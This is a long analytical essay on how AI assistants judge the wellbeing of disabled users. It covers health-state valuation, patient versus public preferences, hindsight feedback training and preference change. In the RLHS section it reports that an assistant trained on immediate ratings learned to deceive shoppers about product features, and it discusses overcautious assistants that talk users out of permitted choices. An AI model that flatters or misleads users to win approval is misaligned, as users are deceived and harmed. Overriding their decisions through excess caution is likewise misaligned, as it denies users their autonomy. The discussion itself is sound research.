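| None | A healthy man wants to write instructions refusing a ventilator if he is ever paralysed from the neck down | It writes the instructions | It writes them if it shares his view of such a life, and otherwise presses him to change them | It tells him what people on ventilators report, then writes what he decides |

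The woman who has used a wheelchair for 15 years knows her current life better than the assistant, an outsider, does, but she doesn't know what life would be like after the operation. The dialysis patients described earlier overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease, and if she makes the same mistake, she will expect too much from walking. This likely error would have pushed her towards the operation, which is a reason to trust her refusal. Similarly, someone deaf from birth who is considering an implant knows deafness well but has no experience of hearing.

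The woman with the job offer has so far experienced mostly the transition. She may be right that she can't manage alone now, but her prediction about the next ten years is much less reliable. The assistant could therefore give more weight to what she says about next month than about the rest of her life. This distinction matters most for decisions that are hard to undo. If she keeps the flat when she moves in with her parents, she can find out whether her prediction was right.

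The healthy man's instructions will matter only if he becomes unable to speak for himself. If he could still communicate, his doctors would ask him, and under the stated-preference view they should follow his new answer. So nobody will be able to check his forecast against his experience when the instructions apply.

Treating his instructions as a simple mistake would still be wrong. The Polish patients on ventilators would choose ventilation again, but that survey didn't include people who had refused it, and only half of the happy group in the French locked-in survey wanted resuscitation. Some people who know such a life well, and don't think it a bad one, would make the same choice he is making.

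### How health economists value illness

Health economists have argued for decades about how far the valuation of a condition should rely on people who have never had it. Health services have to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it, so economists give each condition a health state value, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. They multiply this value by the number of years a person lives in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

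The values often come from the time trade-off, the method the Dutch researchers used with spinal patients. Someone who is indifferent between 10 years in a health state and 7 years in full health gives that state a value of 0.7, so 10 years in it count as 7 QALYs.

Some people would rather die at once than spend 10 years in a severe health state. For these people, interviewers add 10 healthy years before the 10 years in that state, as Al Rabayah, Roudijk and colleagues (2024) did in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan*. If a person finds the combined 20 years as good as *x* healthy years alone, the state's value is (*x* − 10)/10. An answer of 4 years gives −0.6, and the lowest possible value is −1. Before the real questions, the interviewers in Jordan explained the task using life in a wheelchair as an example.

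The newest British values come from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026). The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, giving 3,125 possible states. The researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 UK adults about 102 of these states and estimated the rest with a statistical model. The worst state has a value of −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. Its value was −0.594 in the set from the 1990s, which was based on an older version of the questionnaire.

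Someone in the worst state can't walk, wash or carry on with usual activities, and also has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. A negative value for that state is therefore not evidence that the public underrates life with paralysis. Outsiders may be too optimistic about pain and depression.

The questionnaire's wording is a bigger problem for wheelchair users. Its lowest mobility level, as reproduced in Elliott and Tsuchiya's *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (2022), is "I am unable to walk about". The woman with the job offer would have to tick that box even if she crossed the city alone every day. The value assigned to her answer would then depend on how bad other people imagine it is to be unable to walk.

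Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, say the interview task is hard because people have to imagine, in a short time and from an abstract description, a state they have probably never been in. They think that people construct their preferences on the spot, although researchers usually assume that the answers reveal preferences people already had. They tried another method with 76 people in England, who worked through what mattered to them step by step and could revise their answers. This could make the answers more considered, but people can't learn what a condition is like to live with by reflecting on it.

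#### How patients' values differ

Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference between patients' and the general public's values in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) combined 30 studies in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* and found that patients' values were slightly higher than those of people without the condition, by 0.20 standard deviations. The difference was 0.05 on the time trade-off, or half a year in every ten. There was almost no difference on the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health.

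The gap was larger than these averages when patients valued their own health. Their time trade-off values were then 0.24 higher than other people's, or 2.4 years in every ten. When patients and others valued the same written description, their values differed by only 0.02. The 0.24 figure comes from only three comparisons, so the true figure could be quite different, and the review left out mental health conditions.

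Being ill seems to change how people value their own lives much more than how they value a written description of illness. Lacey and colleagues found something similar with lung disease. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest that people value a health state more highly once it is their own. The descriptions also leave out friends, work and whatever else may make a patient's life worth living.

Developers who recruit disabled raters to correct an AI system may get much the same answers as they would from outsiders if they show the raters a two-line description of an imaginary user. Asking the raters about their own lives would probably be more informative.

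#### Whose values should count

According to Elliott and Tsuchiya, national agencies in England, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands recommend using values from people who imagine the health states, while Sweden's agency prefers the judgements of people who are in them. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, collected the arguments on both sides from 82 articles.

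Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers fund the treatments and so should have a say in how health services spend the money. They add that anyone may fall ill, and that people who don't yet know which illness they will get can judge impartially between illnesses, whereas patients have an interest in the result. Patients may also have forgotten what full health is like or lowered their expectations, so the adaptive preference objection applies here too. Supporters of patients' values reply that patients know the condition, while the public overlooks how people adapt, concentrates on losses and may be prejudiced against disabled people.

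Helgesson and colleagues object that the argument about taxpayers is about who should decide on spending, not what a condition is like. They also doubt that self-interest distorts patients' answers much, because patients tend to give their conditions higher values than the public does, which makes treatments that would improve their health look less worthwhile. They tentatively conclude that people who have experienced a condition are the more accurate source.

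Each side also claims its values are better for patients, and each is right about some treatments. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.50 and patients value it at 0.74, a gap the size of the one Peeters and Stiggelbout found for patients' own health.

| Treatment | QALYs gained with the public's value | QALYs gained with patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition in someone with 10 years to live | 5.0 | 2.6 |
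| Gives someone with the condition 10 more years, without curing it | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The public's low value makes a cure look nearly twice as worthwhile as patients' values do, and makes saving the life of someone who will remain disabled look less worthwhile. Even with patients' values, ten more years for a disabled person count as 7.4 years for a healthy person.

American law restricts the use of such measures but does not settle whose values they should contain. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504, the law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. One provision forbids organisations the department funds from denying or limiting care based on a measure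 that discounts the value of extending life because of disability.

Texas, Alaska and Florida asked a court to strike down the whole rule. On 31 August 2026 they and the department agreed to remove only the provisions listed in their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). These all concern serving disabled people in the most integrated setting, which broadly means in the community rather than in institutions. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had declined to defend them. The court issued its order on 23 September, according to LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026). The settlement left the provision on valuing life in place, but it dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so they could challenge the rest of the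 rule again.

#### What carries over to an assistant

The argument that taxpayers should have a say doesn't apply when an assistant advises one person about her own life. The public isn't paying for the woman's move and won't live with the result. The remaining considerations are the greater accuracy of people with experience and her right to decide.

Substituting experienced people's preferences for hers would be a mistake if those people want different things as well as knowing more. Elliott and Tsuchiya looked for signs of this in the choices of 802 people in the UK. They reasoned that someone who merely knows more about depression should value depression differently but value pain much as others do. People with serious anxiety or depression valued those conditions no differently from similar people without them, but put a lower value on lives with pain. Elliott and Tsuchiya take this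 as a sign of different preferences. However, people with serious depression may also have been in pain more often, and Elliott and Tsuchiya did not account for this when they matched respondents.

If they are right, an assistant can use what people have learned from living a certain kind of life without adopting their priorities. A paralysed man who cares little for his career can tell the woman how tiring full-time work is, but not whether the work is worth the effort to her.

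Dowie (2026), in *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, proposes a similar division of labour for medicine. The clinician predicts which health state each treatment would lead to, and the patient supplies the values, with the public average shown only for comparison. Dowie cites a UK study in which characteristics such as age, religion and having children together explained just 8% of the variation in people's values, so averages are a poor guide to any one patient's values. But a newly injured patient who values life five years on is still partly forecasting what that life will be like, and the method would record the forecast precisely without correcting it.

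### Feedback before and after the consequences

A rater who judges advice as soon as a conversation ends has to guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters see the outcome first. They trained language models to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses, while a larger language model played the customer and judged the advice. In the standard version, the larger model compared conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, it compared them after the researchers had simulated what the customer did next and how it turned out, such as whether a television she bought had the resolution she needed.

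Under standard training, the shopping assistant's satisfaction ratings rose while customers' results got worse. The assistant had learned to raise customers' hopes, for instance by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked. With hindsight training, both ratings and results improved.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored the actual result as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product was unsuitable, and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

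| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual results | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have thought the two assistants equally good. This supports the worry that immediate approval is a poor guide to what serves a user. In principle, ratings made in hindsight would also expose an assistant that underestimates how well a user will do, since a rater who saw the woman thriving in her job would mark down the reply that urged her to wait.

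That depends on where the outcomes come from. Liang and colleagues argue that even outcomes simulated by the AI system itself reduce the problem, because an assistant can't change the simulated outcome of a purchase by making the user more hopeful about it. This removes an incentive to distort but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulation. A model can look up a television's resolution in a table, but to simulate the woman's second year in the new city, it has to forecast her wellbeing. If it forecasts 4 when her wellbeing would actually be 7, the rater will see a bad outcome follow the encouraging reply, and training will reinforce the outsiders' mistake.

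Real outcomes would avoid this, but they show only what happened to people who acted. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing further. Suppose an assistant talks ten wheelchair users out of jobs in which their life satisfaction would have been 7, and they stay at home, where it is 6. A year later they are doing reasonably well and have no reason to complain about the advice. An overly optimistic assistant leaves many users disappointed, whereas the harm from excessive caution mostly goes unnoticed. There is no later rating from someone who refused a ventilator.

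### When experience changes what people want

Relying on hindsight is also difficult because a person's preferences may have changed by the time she looks back. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order her some. To follow her stated preference, the assistant must decide which of the two requests counts.

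They compare eight rules for making that decision. An invented version of the job offer shows how the rules can conflict. Without encouragement from the assistant, the woman would stay at home. At the start, she rates each year at home at 2 and each year away at −1. If she moves, then after the first year she rates each year away at 3. If she stays, her ratings don't change. Over five years, four of the rules give these totals.

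| Whose ratings count | Staying | Moving | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 10 | −5 | Staying |
| Hers at the end | 10 | 15 | Moving |
| Hers in each year as she lives it | 10 | 11 | Moving |
| Hers in the first year, ignoring later years | 2 | −1 | Staying |

The year-by-year rule's recommendation also depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Over three years, moving scores −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 and staying scores 6, so the assistant would recommend staying instead.

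Two other rules use the preferences she would have developed without the assistant. One judges everything by them, and the other forbids the assistant to change them. Both favour staying. Another rule treats a single set of preferences as correct, but someone has to choose the set. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the assistant may act only if every version of her would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. At the start she rates moving −5 and staying 10, so the assistant could not encourage her to move, even if she would later be glad she had moved.

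They conclude that each of the eight rules either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Following early preferences can even harm the person who holds them. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry.

The numbers also don't show why her ratings changed. They could be the same whether she had thought that nobody in a wheelchair could manage in a strange city and found out that she could, or an assistant had gradually persuaded her to care about nothing but work. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which the influence can seem welcome or sinister depending on the story attached to the same numbers.

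Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who learn more about what they want from people whose values change. If the woman's first rating rested on a false belief about wheelchair users, her later rating is better informed, and an assistant has good reason to give it more weight. If she has come to care more about achievement and less about friendship, the assistant has no obvious reason to favor her later rating over her first. Adaptation to disability often involves both kinds of change. Many of the transplant patients described earlier had learned what their new lives were like and changed their priorities.

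People sometimes change their minds without learning anything or changing their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the questions each time. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The study lasted no more than about two weeks, and participants saw no outcomes from their choices between sessions. So if the woman wants the job on Monday and not on Thursday, she may just be finding the choice hard. An assistant could not tell from her two answers alone whether she had learned something.

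*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should govern that influence. Among other conditions, Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse their resulting values on reflection, and those values to be well grounded in fact and free of manipulation. Endorsement alone would not help the woman choose, because in the example she ends up content with whichever option she took. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Requiring her values to be grounded in fact would help more, because it would rule out a preference for staying that depended on a false belief about life in a wheelchair.

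Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when preferences change. That is true among friends who know each other's lives, but it is less reassuring about disability, where well-meaning helpers, including staff who treat new spinal injuries, have often greatly underestimated how good life would be for the people they were helping.

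## Ways to use self-reports and leave the decision to the user

In their published guidelines for model behavior, Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want a model to care about a user's wellbeing without taking over her decisions. They give less guidance on how the model should judge her wellbeing, so outsiders' low expectations could still affect its advice.

### What developers tell their models

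In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. When Claude helps someone, it should consider what she is asking for, why she wants it, any unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term flourishing. If she wants Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can object but should then fix it her way. Anthropic considers the risk of being too cautious just as real as the risk of causing harm. It also wants Claude to avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

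To serve people's wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. People widely see flattery and manipulation as harmful, moralising as disrespectful and honesty as caring. This is good guidance on how to talk to the woman with the job offer, but not on how satisfied she is likely to be in three years. Much of the accumulated wisdom on that question comes from outsiders and is too pessimistic.

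OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two of these values. Supporting human agency means helping people understand their situation and make their own choices. Acting with care means considering the circumstances of the people affected, respecting the norms of the setting and producing dependable work. Neither definition includes a way to judge how well someone's life is going.

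OpenAI is more specific about paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post on the revision, quotes a warning that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may consider how a user would respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked, and it may raise these with her. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. An assistant that followed this guidance could estimate the woman's interests but could not act on that estimate against her wishes.

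A low forecast of wellbeing could still determine which consequences the assistant raises. If it predicts that full-time work will exhaust a paralysed person, it will treat fatigue as something she has overlooked, and it may not mention that another year at home could also go badly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. One quoted example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The job is a harder case because outsiders and wheelchair users disagree about it, while most people would agree about the email.

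Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Asking before inferring

The woman knows how satisfied she is, why she wants the job and whether she is in pain, so an AI system could ask her a few questions instead of making several guesses. Wohn and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic people asked a chatbot for advice about communicating at work. The participants preferred the chatbot to a human adviser, but some found that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them.

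Anthropic's instruction to ask when a request is ambiguous may not prevent this, because a model that confidently predicts that paralysis makes people miserable will not treat the request as ambiguous. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals. This test is more useful, and it would also work for assumptions about wellbeing. Before advising the woman, the assistant could check whether its advice would change if her life satisfaction were 7 instead of 4. If it would, the assistant should ask her. It has no reason to ask if she only wants it to correct the spelling in a cover letter.

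Questions take time, and some are intrusive. An assistant that asked only wheelchair users about their mood before discussing a job would be treating them as patients. It can mostly avoid this by starting with the questions it would ask anyone considering the same move, such as what attracts them to the work and who they know in the city.

### Why her answer is not enough

Suppose the assistant expects someone with a recent spinal injury to have a life satisfaction of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The woman says hers is 7. Her answer is an imperfect measure, because it might differ slightly on another day, so give it a standard deviation of 1. The usual way to combine two uncertain figures is to weight each by 1 divided by its standard deviation squared:

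(3.5/1.5² + 7/1²) / (1/1.5² + 1/1²) = 5.9.

Her answer gets 69% of the weight and the assistant's expectation gets 31%. Although the assistant asked her and believed her, its estimate is still more than a point below her answer. If it had expected 6.5, with the same standard deviation, its estimate would be 6.8, which is 0.9 points higher. That difference is more than twice the effect of becoming unemployed mentioned in the 64-country study. She would have to answer 7 about ten times, with independent errors, to raise the lower estimate to 6.8.

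The expectation matters even more when the assistant gives her answer less weight. It might do so because it suspects that she is in denial, or because it is forecasting her satisfaction in three years, which today's answer predicts less well. The table shows the effect of raising the standard deviation of her answer from 1 to 3.

| Assistant's expectation | Estimate if her answer has a standard deviation of 1 | Estimate if her answer has a standard deviation of 3 |
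|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The added doubt about her answer lowers the estimate by 1.7 points with the low expectation, but by only 0.2 with the corrected one. Any assistant that starts with a low expectation and treats what she says as uncertain will tend to underestimate her wellbeing in the same way.

### Supplying survey findings

Developers could correct the expectation by giving the assistant survey findings from people with the user's condition, either in training or by having it look them up when she mentions her injury. For spinal injuries, useful findings would include average life satisfaction by years since injury, how widely answers vary, how much difference pain makes, and how many people did not reply.

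The findings should be specific to a condition. A general statement that disabled people are happier than outsiders think could also raise forecasts for chronic pain, just as the sentence about African countries changed a model's forecasts for other countries. But specific findings are scarce, and for rare conditions there may be only one small survey that misses most of the unhappiest people. The assistant should tell the user where a figure comes from so that she can judge whether the people surveyed resemble her.

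An assistant can use the same findings to correct the user's own forecast. Someone seven months past an accident may not know that satisfaction often partly recovers over the following years, or that for some people it doesn't. The assistant can tell her this and still leave the decision to her, as long as it helps her whatever she decides. It would start to override her if it kept repeating the point or delayed its help until she agreed.

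There is little evidence that such information changes people's decisions. In experiments by Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, thinking about adaptation changed how people valued a condition in one study but not in a larger one. So an assistant shouldn't conclude that the woman has misunderstood the findings just because she still wants the same thing after hearing them.

### Changing whose choices train the model

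In the earlier example with two replies, the reward model favoured the cautious one when at least about 65% of the raters were outsiders. A developer couldn't recruit enough paralysed raters to get below that share across all its data, but it could send the comparisons that mention a spinal injury to people who have one.

There are few such people, and those with the time and energy for paid rating may be doing better than average. People in severe pain would probably be the least likely to sign up. Raters with the same condition will also disagree, and a developer that treated their disagreement as poor work would discard the information it had paid for.

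Ding and colleagues offer a way to spend a limited budget of human answers. They use "welfare" to mean how accurately the training data represents each person's preferences, which has nothing to do with how well her life is going. For each person they define a utility, *U*, equal to 1 minus the average error in the data about her choices. The value of asking her about one more comparison is then roughly proportional to

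error × priority × (*U* + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

The error is how wrong the model's prediction of her choice is likely to be. The developer sets ρ and the priority, which is higher for people in a chosen group. Lower values of ρ favour people whose preferences the data represents badly.

In one of their main settings, the chosen group had a priority of 2 and ρ was −5. Suppose wheelchair users are the chosen group, and the data represents one of them with a *U* of 0.7 and a user outside the group with a *U* of 0.9. If the expected error is the same for both, asking the wheelchair user is worth about five times as much as asking the other user, since 2 × (1.4/1.2)⁶ ≈ 5.

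Ding and colleagues prove that a method aiming only for the best average accuracy can represent one group badly, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum requirements. Setting the right priorities can prevent this. The chosen group in their experiments was a random 10% of the characters, so the results show that the method can direct questions to a group, but they don't show how well it would work for disabled people.

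Priorities only partly make up for a mistake that all the models share. In the earlier example, the models estimated an error of 0.09 for a wheelchair user's choice when the true figure was 0.73. A priority of 2 would raise the estimate to 0.18, still below the 0.25 for a comparison on which a model is undecided, so the system would ask someone else. A priority of 3 would raise it to 0.27, which would be enough here, but nobody would know in advance what priority to set. It would be safer to reserve some of the budget for people with the condition, whatever the models predict.

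The models in these experiments learned to predict each person's choices from a profile. An assistant could tailor its reply to the woman in the same way, but only if it had information about her injury and used it well.

### Letting users control how a diagnosis affects advice

Mentioning a diagnosis can help or harm the user. In research that Wohn and colleagues review, some autistic people felt they had to mention their autism to get relevant advice, while others feared stigma or a leak of private information. In another study they cite, a model replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who mentioned being "an autistic dad." The autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether more cautious advice was welcome, so no single default would suit everyone.

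Users could instead choose what the assistant does with the information. The woman might let it consider her injury when checking for lifts and accessible flats, but not when judging how she would cope with the work, because her wheelchair is a poor reason to doubt that she would enjoy the job. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to apply the same standards to similar cases and not to show preferences based on protected traits unless the law or the context required it.

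As Mowshowitz summarises it, the new Model Spec adds guidance that a model should adjust to what it remembers about a user without overgeneralising, and do so silently or naturally where possible. Silent adjustment is convenient when the model remembers which programming language a user prefers. But if it gave her more cautious advice because she mentioned a wheelchair in March, she would not know why and could not object.

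An assistant could draft its advice twice, once with the diagnosis and once without, and tell the woman if the two recommendations differed. This would take more computing time, but developers could also use the comparison to check whether a model ignores a diagnosis when a user tells it to. If the assistant ignored the diagnosis completely, though, she might miss a useful warning, such as one about pressure sores from long hours in her chair.

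### The advice each view would give

Suppose the woman has answered the assistant's questions. She rates her life at 7, has little pain and sleeps well. She misses demanding work and worries mainly about leaving her friends.

On the stated-preference view, the assistant drafts her acceptance letter and lists what she has to arrange before moving. This respects her decision, but unless she asks, the assistant may never suggest that she check the office lift before she signs or ask the firm for a later start.

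On the inferred-interest view, the assistant's advice depends on its estimate of her satisfaction before she answered. If its initial estimate was 3.5, it revises that to 5.9, concludes that she is coping less well than she says and urges her to wait a year. If its initial estimate was 6.5, it revises that to 6.8 and may encourage her to go. Two assistants could therefore give her opposite advice based on the same answers.

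On the self-report view, the assistant tells her that satisfaction often partly recovers in the years after a spinal injury, that people vary a lot, and that pain and isolation make a poor outcome more likely. It also says it found little about people who moved for work so soon after an injury. It suggests visiting the office, finding an accessible flat before she settles for an inaccessible one, and keeping her current home for a few months if she can afford to, then helps her write the acceptance.

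This last assistant helps her most, and she can check its reasons and reject them. Its answer may be longer than she wanted, so the assistant should start with whatever would be hardest to fix after she signs.

The assistant can give its opinion and still leave the decision to her. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend with a professional's knowledge, who speaks frankly and offers an opinion where relevant. If she asks what it would do, it can say that the job sounds worth taking, but that the lift and the flat might change its mind.

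### Hard cases

#### Suicidal crisis

An assistant should not leave the decision to someone in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The model should acknowledge how painful this is, encourage the user to contact someone they trust, and give the number of a crisis line. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the model changes the subject or says there are many great things to live for.

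This response doesn't depend on a forecast of the user's wellbeing, so it suits a paralysed user as well as anyone else. The particular danger for disabled people is that an assistant might find their wish to die reasonable because it expects their lives to be bad. Someone who becomes suicidal in the months after an injury should get the same urgent help as someone who becomes suicidal after a divorce. But if a person with a long illness calmly asks about the law on assisted dying, that is not in itself a sign of crisis, and the assistant can answer.

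#### Coercion

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to sign her accident compensation over to her brother, and mentions that he reads her messages. She may be stating his wish rather than her own. Her self-report of her wellbeing is also unreliable, because she might not dare to say that she is unhappy living with him.

The assistant should not help with the transfer until she can speak freely. It could say that anyone making a decision this big should see an independent solicitor, which is true and gives her brother little reason to be angry with her. It should not suspect him merely because he helps her wash and dress. Many disabled adults rely on relatives, and treating this as a sign of coercion would mean discounting their preferences because they are disabled.

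#### Severe cognitive impairment

People with severe cognitive impairments can sometimes say how they are doing, as most of the care-home residents with dementia described earlier could. So if a daughter asks what would be best for a father with such an impairment, the assistant should first suggest that she ask him short questions about this at a time of day when he is alert.

If the patient can't answer, the assistant can ask his carer to answer as he would rather than give her own opinion, since this brings carers' ratings closer to patients'. It can also ask her what he seeks out and what he resists. If he can't make the decision himself, it falls to whoever has the legal authority. The assistant can help that person, but it should present its estimate as a guess based on someone else's observations.

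#### Irreversible treatment soon after an injury

A man who broke his neck five weeks ago wants his doctors to turn off his ventilator, and he asks an assistant to help him write to them. He is predicting what decades of life would be like based on five weeks in hospital, and if the doctors do as he asks, he will never find out whether he was right.

The assistant should ask about his pain and his mood, and whether he feels at immediate risk. It should offer to tell him what people say after years on a ventilator, including those who would not want resuscitation. It should also suggest that he talk to someone with a similar injury, and ask whether the decision could wait a few months.

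Waiting usually keeps both options open, but he might spend those months in misery. If he accepts ventilation for now in a country that doesn't let patients stop it, such as Poland at the time of the survey described earlier, he may be unable to refuse it later. If he has heard all this and still wants to refuse treatment, the assistant should help him explain his reasons clearly. His doctors can examine him and assess whether he is able to make the decision, which an assistant can't do from a conversation.

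The assistant has stronger grounds for urging delay if the man's own words suggest that his judgement is impaired. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to get closer to universal truths. The model should encourage rest and a conversation with someone before it looks for flights. The sleeplessness and the strange plan justify this caution, regardless of any diagnosis. Similarly, confusion or severe depression would be a reason to press the man to wait, but paralysis alone would not.

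### Telling a suffering person that they will adapt

An assistant that has learned to expect people to adapt can overestimate the wellbeing of those who are doing badly. Suppose a man has lived with a spinal injury for six years and rates his life satisfaction at 2. If the assistant expects 6.5 before seeing his rating, it will estimate 3.4, using the standard deviations given earlier. With the outsiders' expectation of 3.5, it would have estimated 2.5, much closer to his rating.

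The corrected expectation is better on average but worse for him. Allowing for more variation between people would help. With a standard deviation of 2, which is closer to what surveys find, the estimate would fall to 2.9. Even then, an expectation centred on the average would fit hardly anyone in a group as divided as the respondents to the locked-in syndrome survey.

Telling him that people adapt would do more harm than an estimate that is too high. Wellbeing tends to recover in the first few years after an injury, and his was six years ago. He may have pain or depression, which people adapt to less well. He might also conclude that he has failed at something other people manage. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid unrealistic reassurance and not to pretend to know what a user is going through, and both instructions apply here.

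His low rating may have fixable causes, such as untreated pain, a wheelchair that no longer fits or a care worker who comes too late for him to get to work. The assistant should ask what is making his life hard and help with that. If someone newly injured asks whether life will get better, the assistant can say that it often does, partly and over several years. It should add that there is no reason to delay treatment for pain or depression in the meantime.
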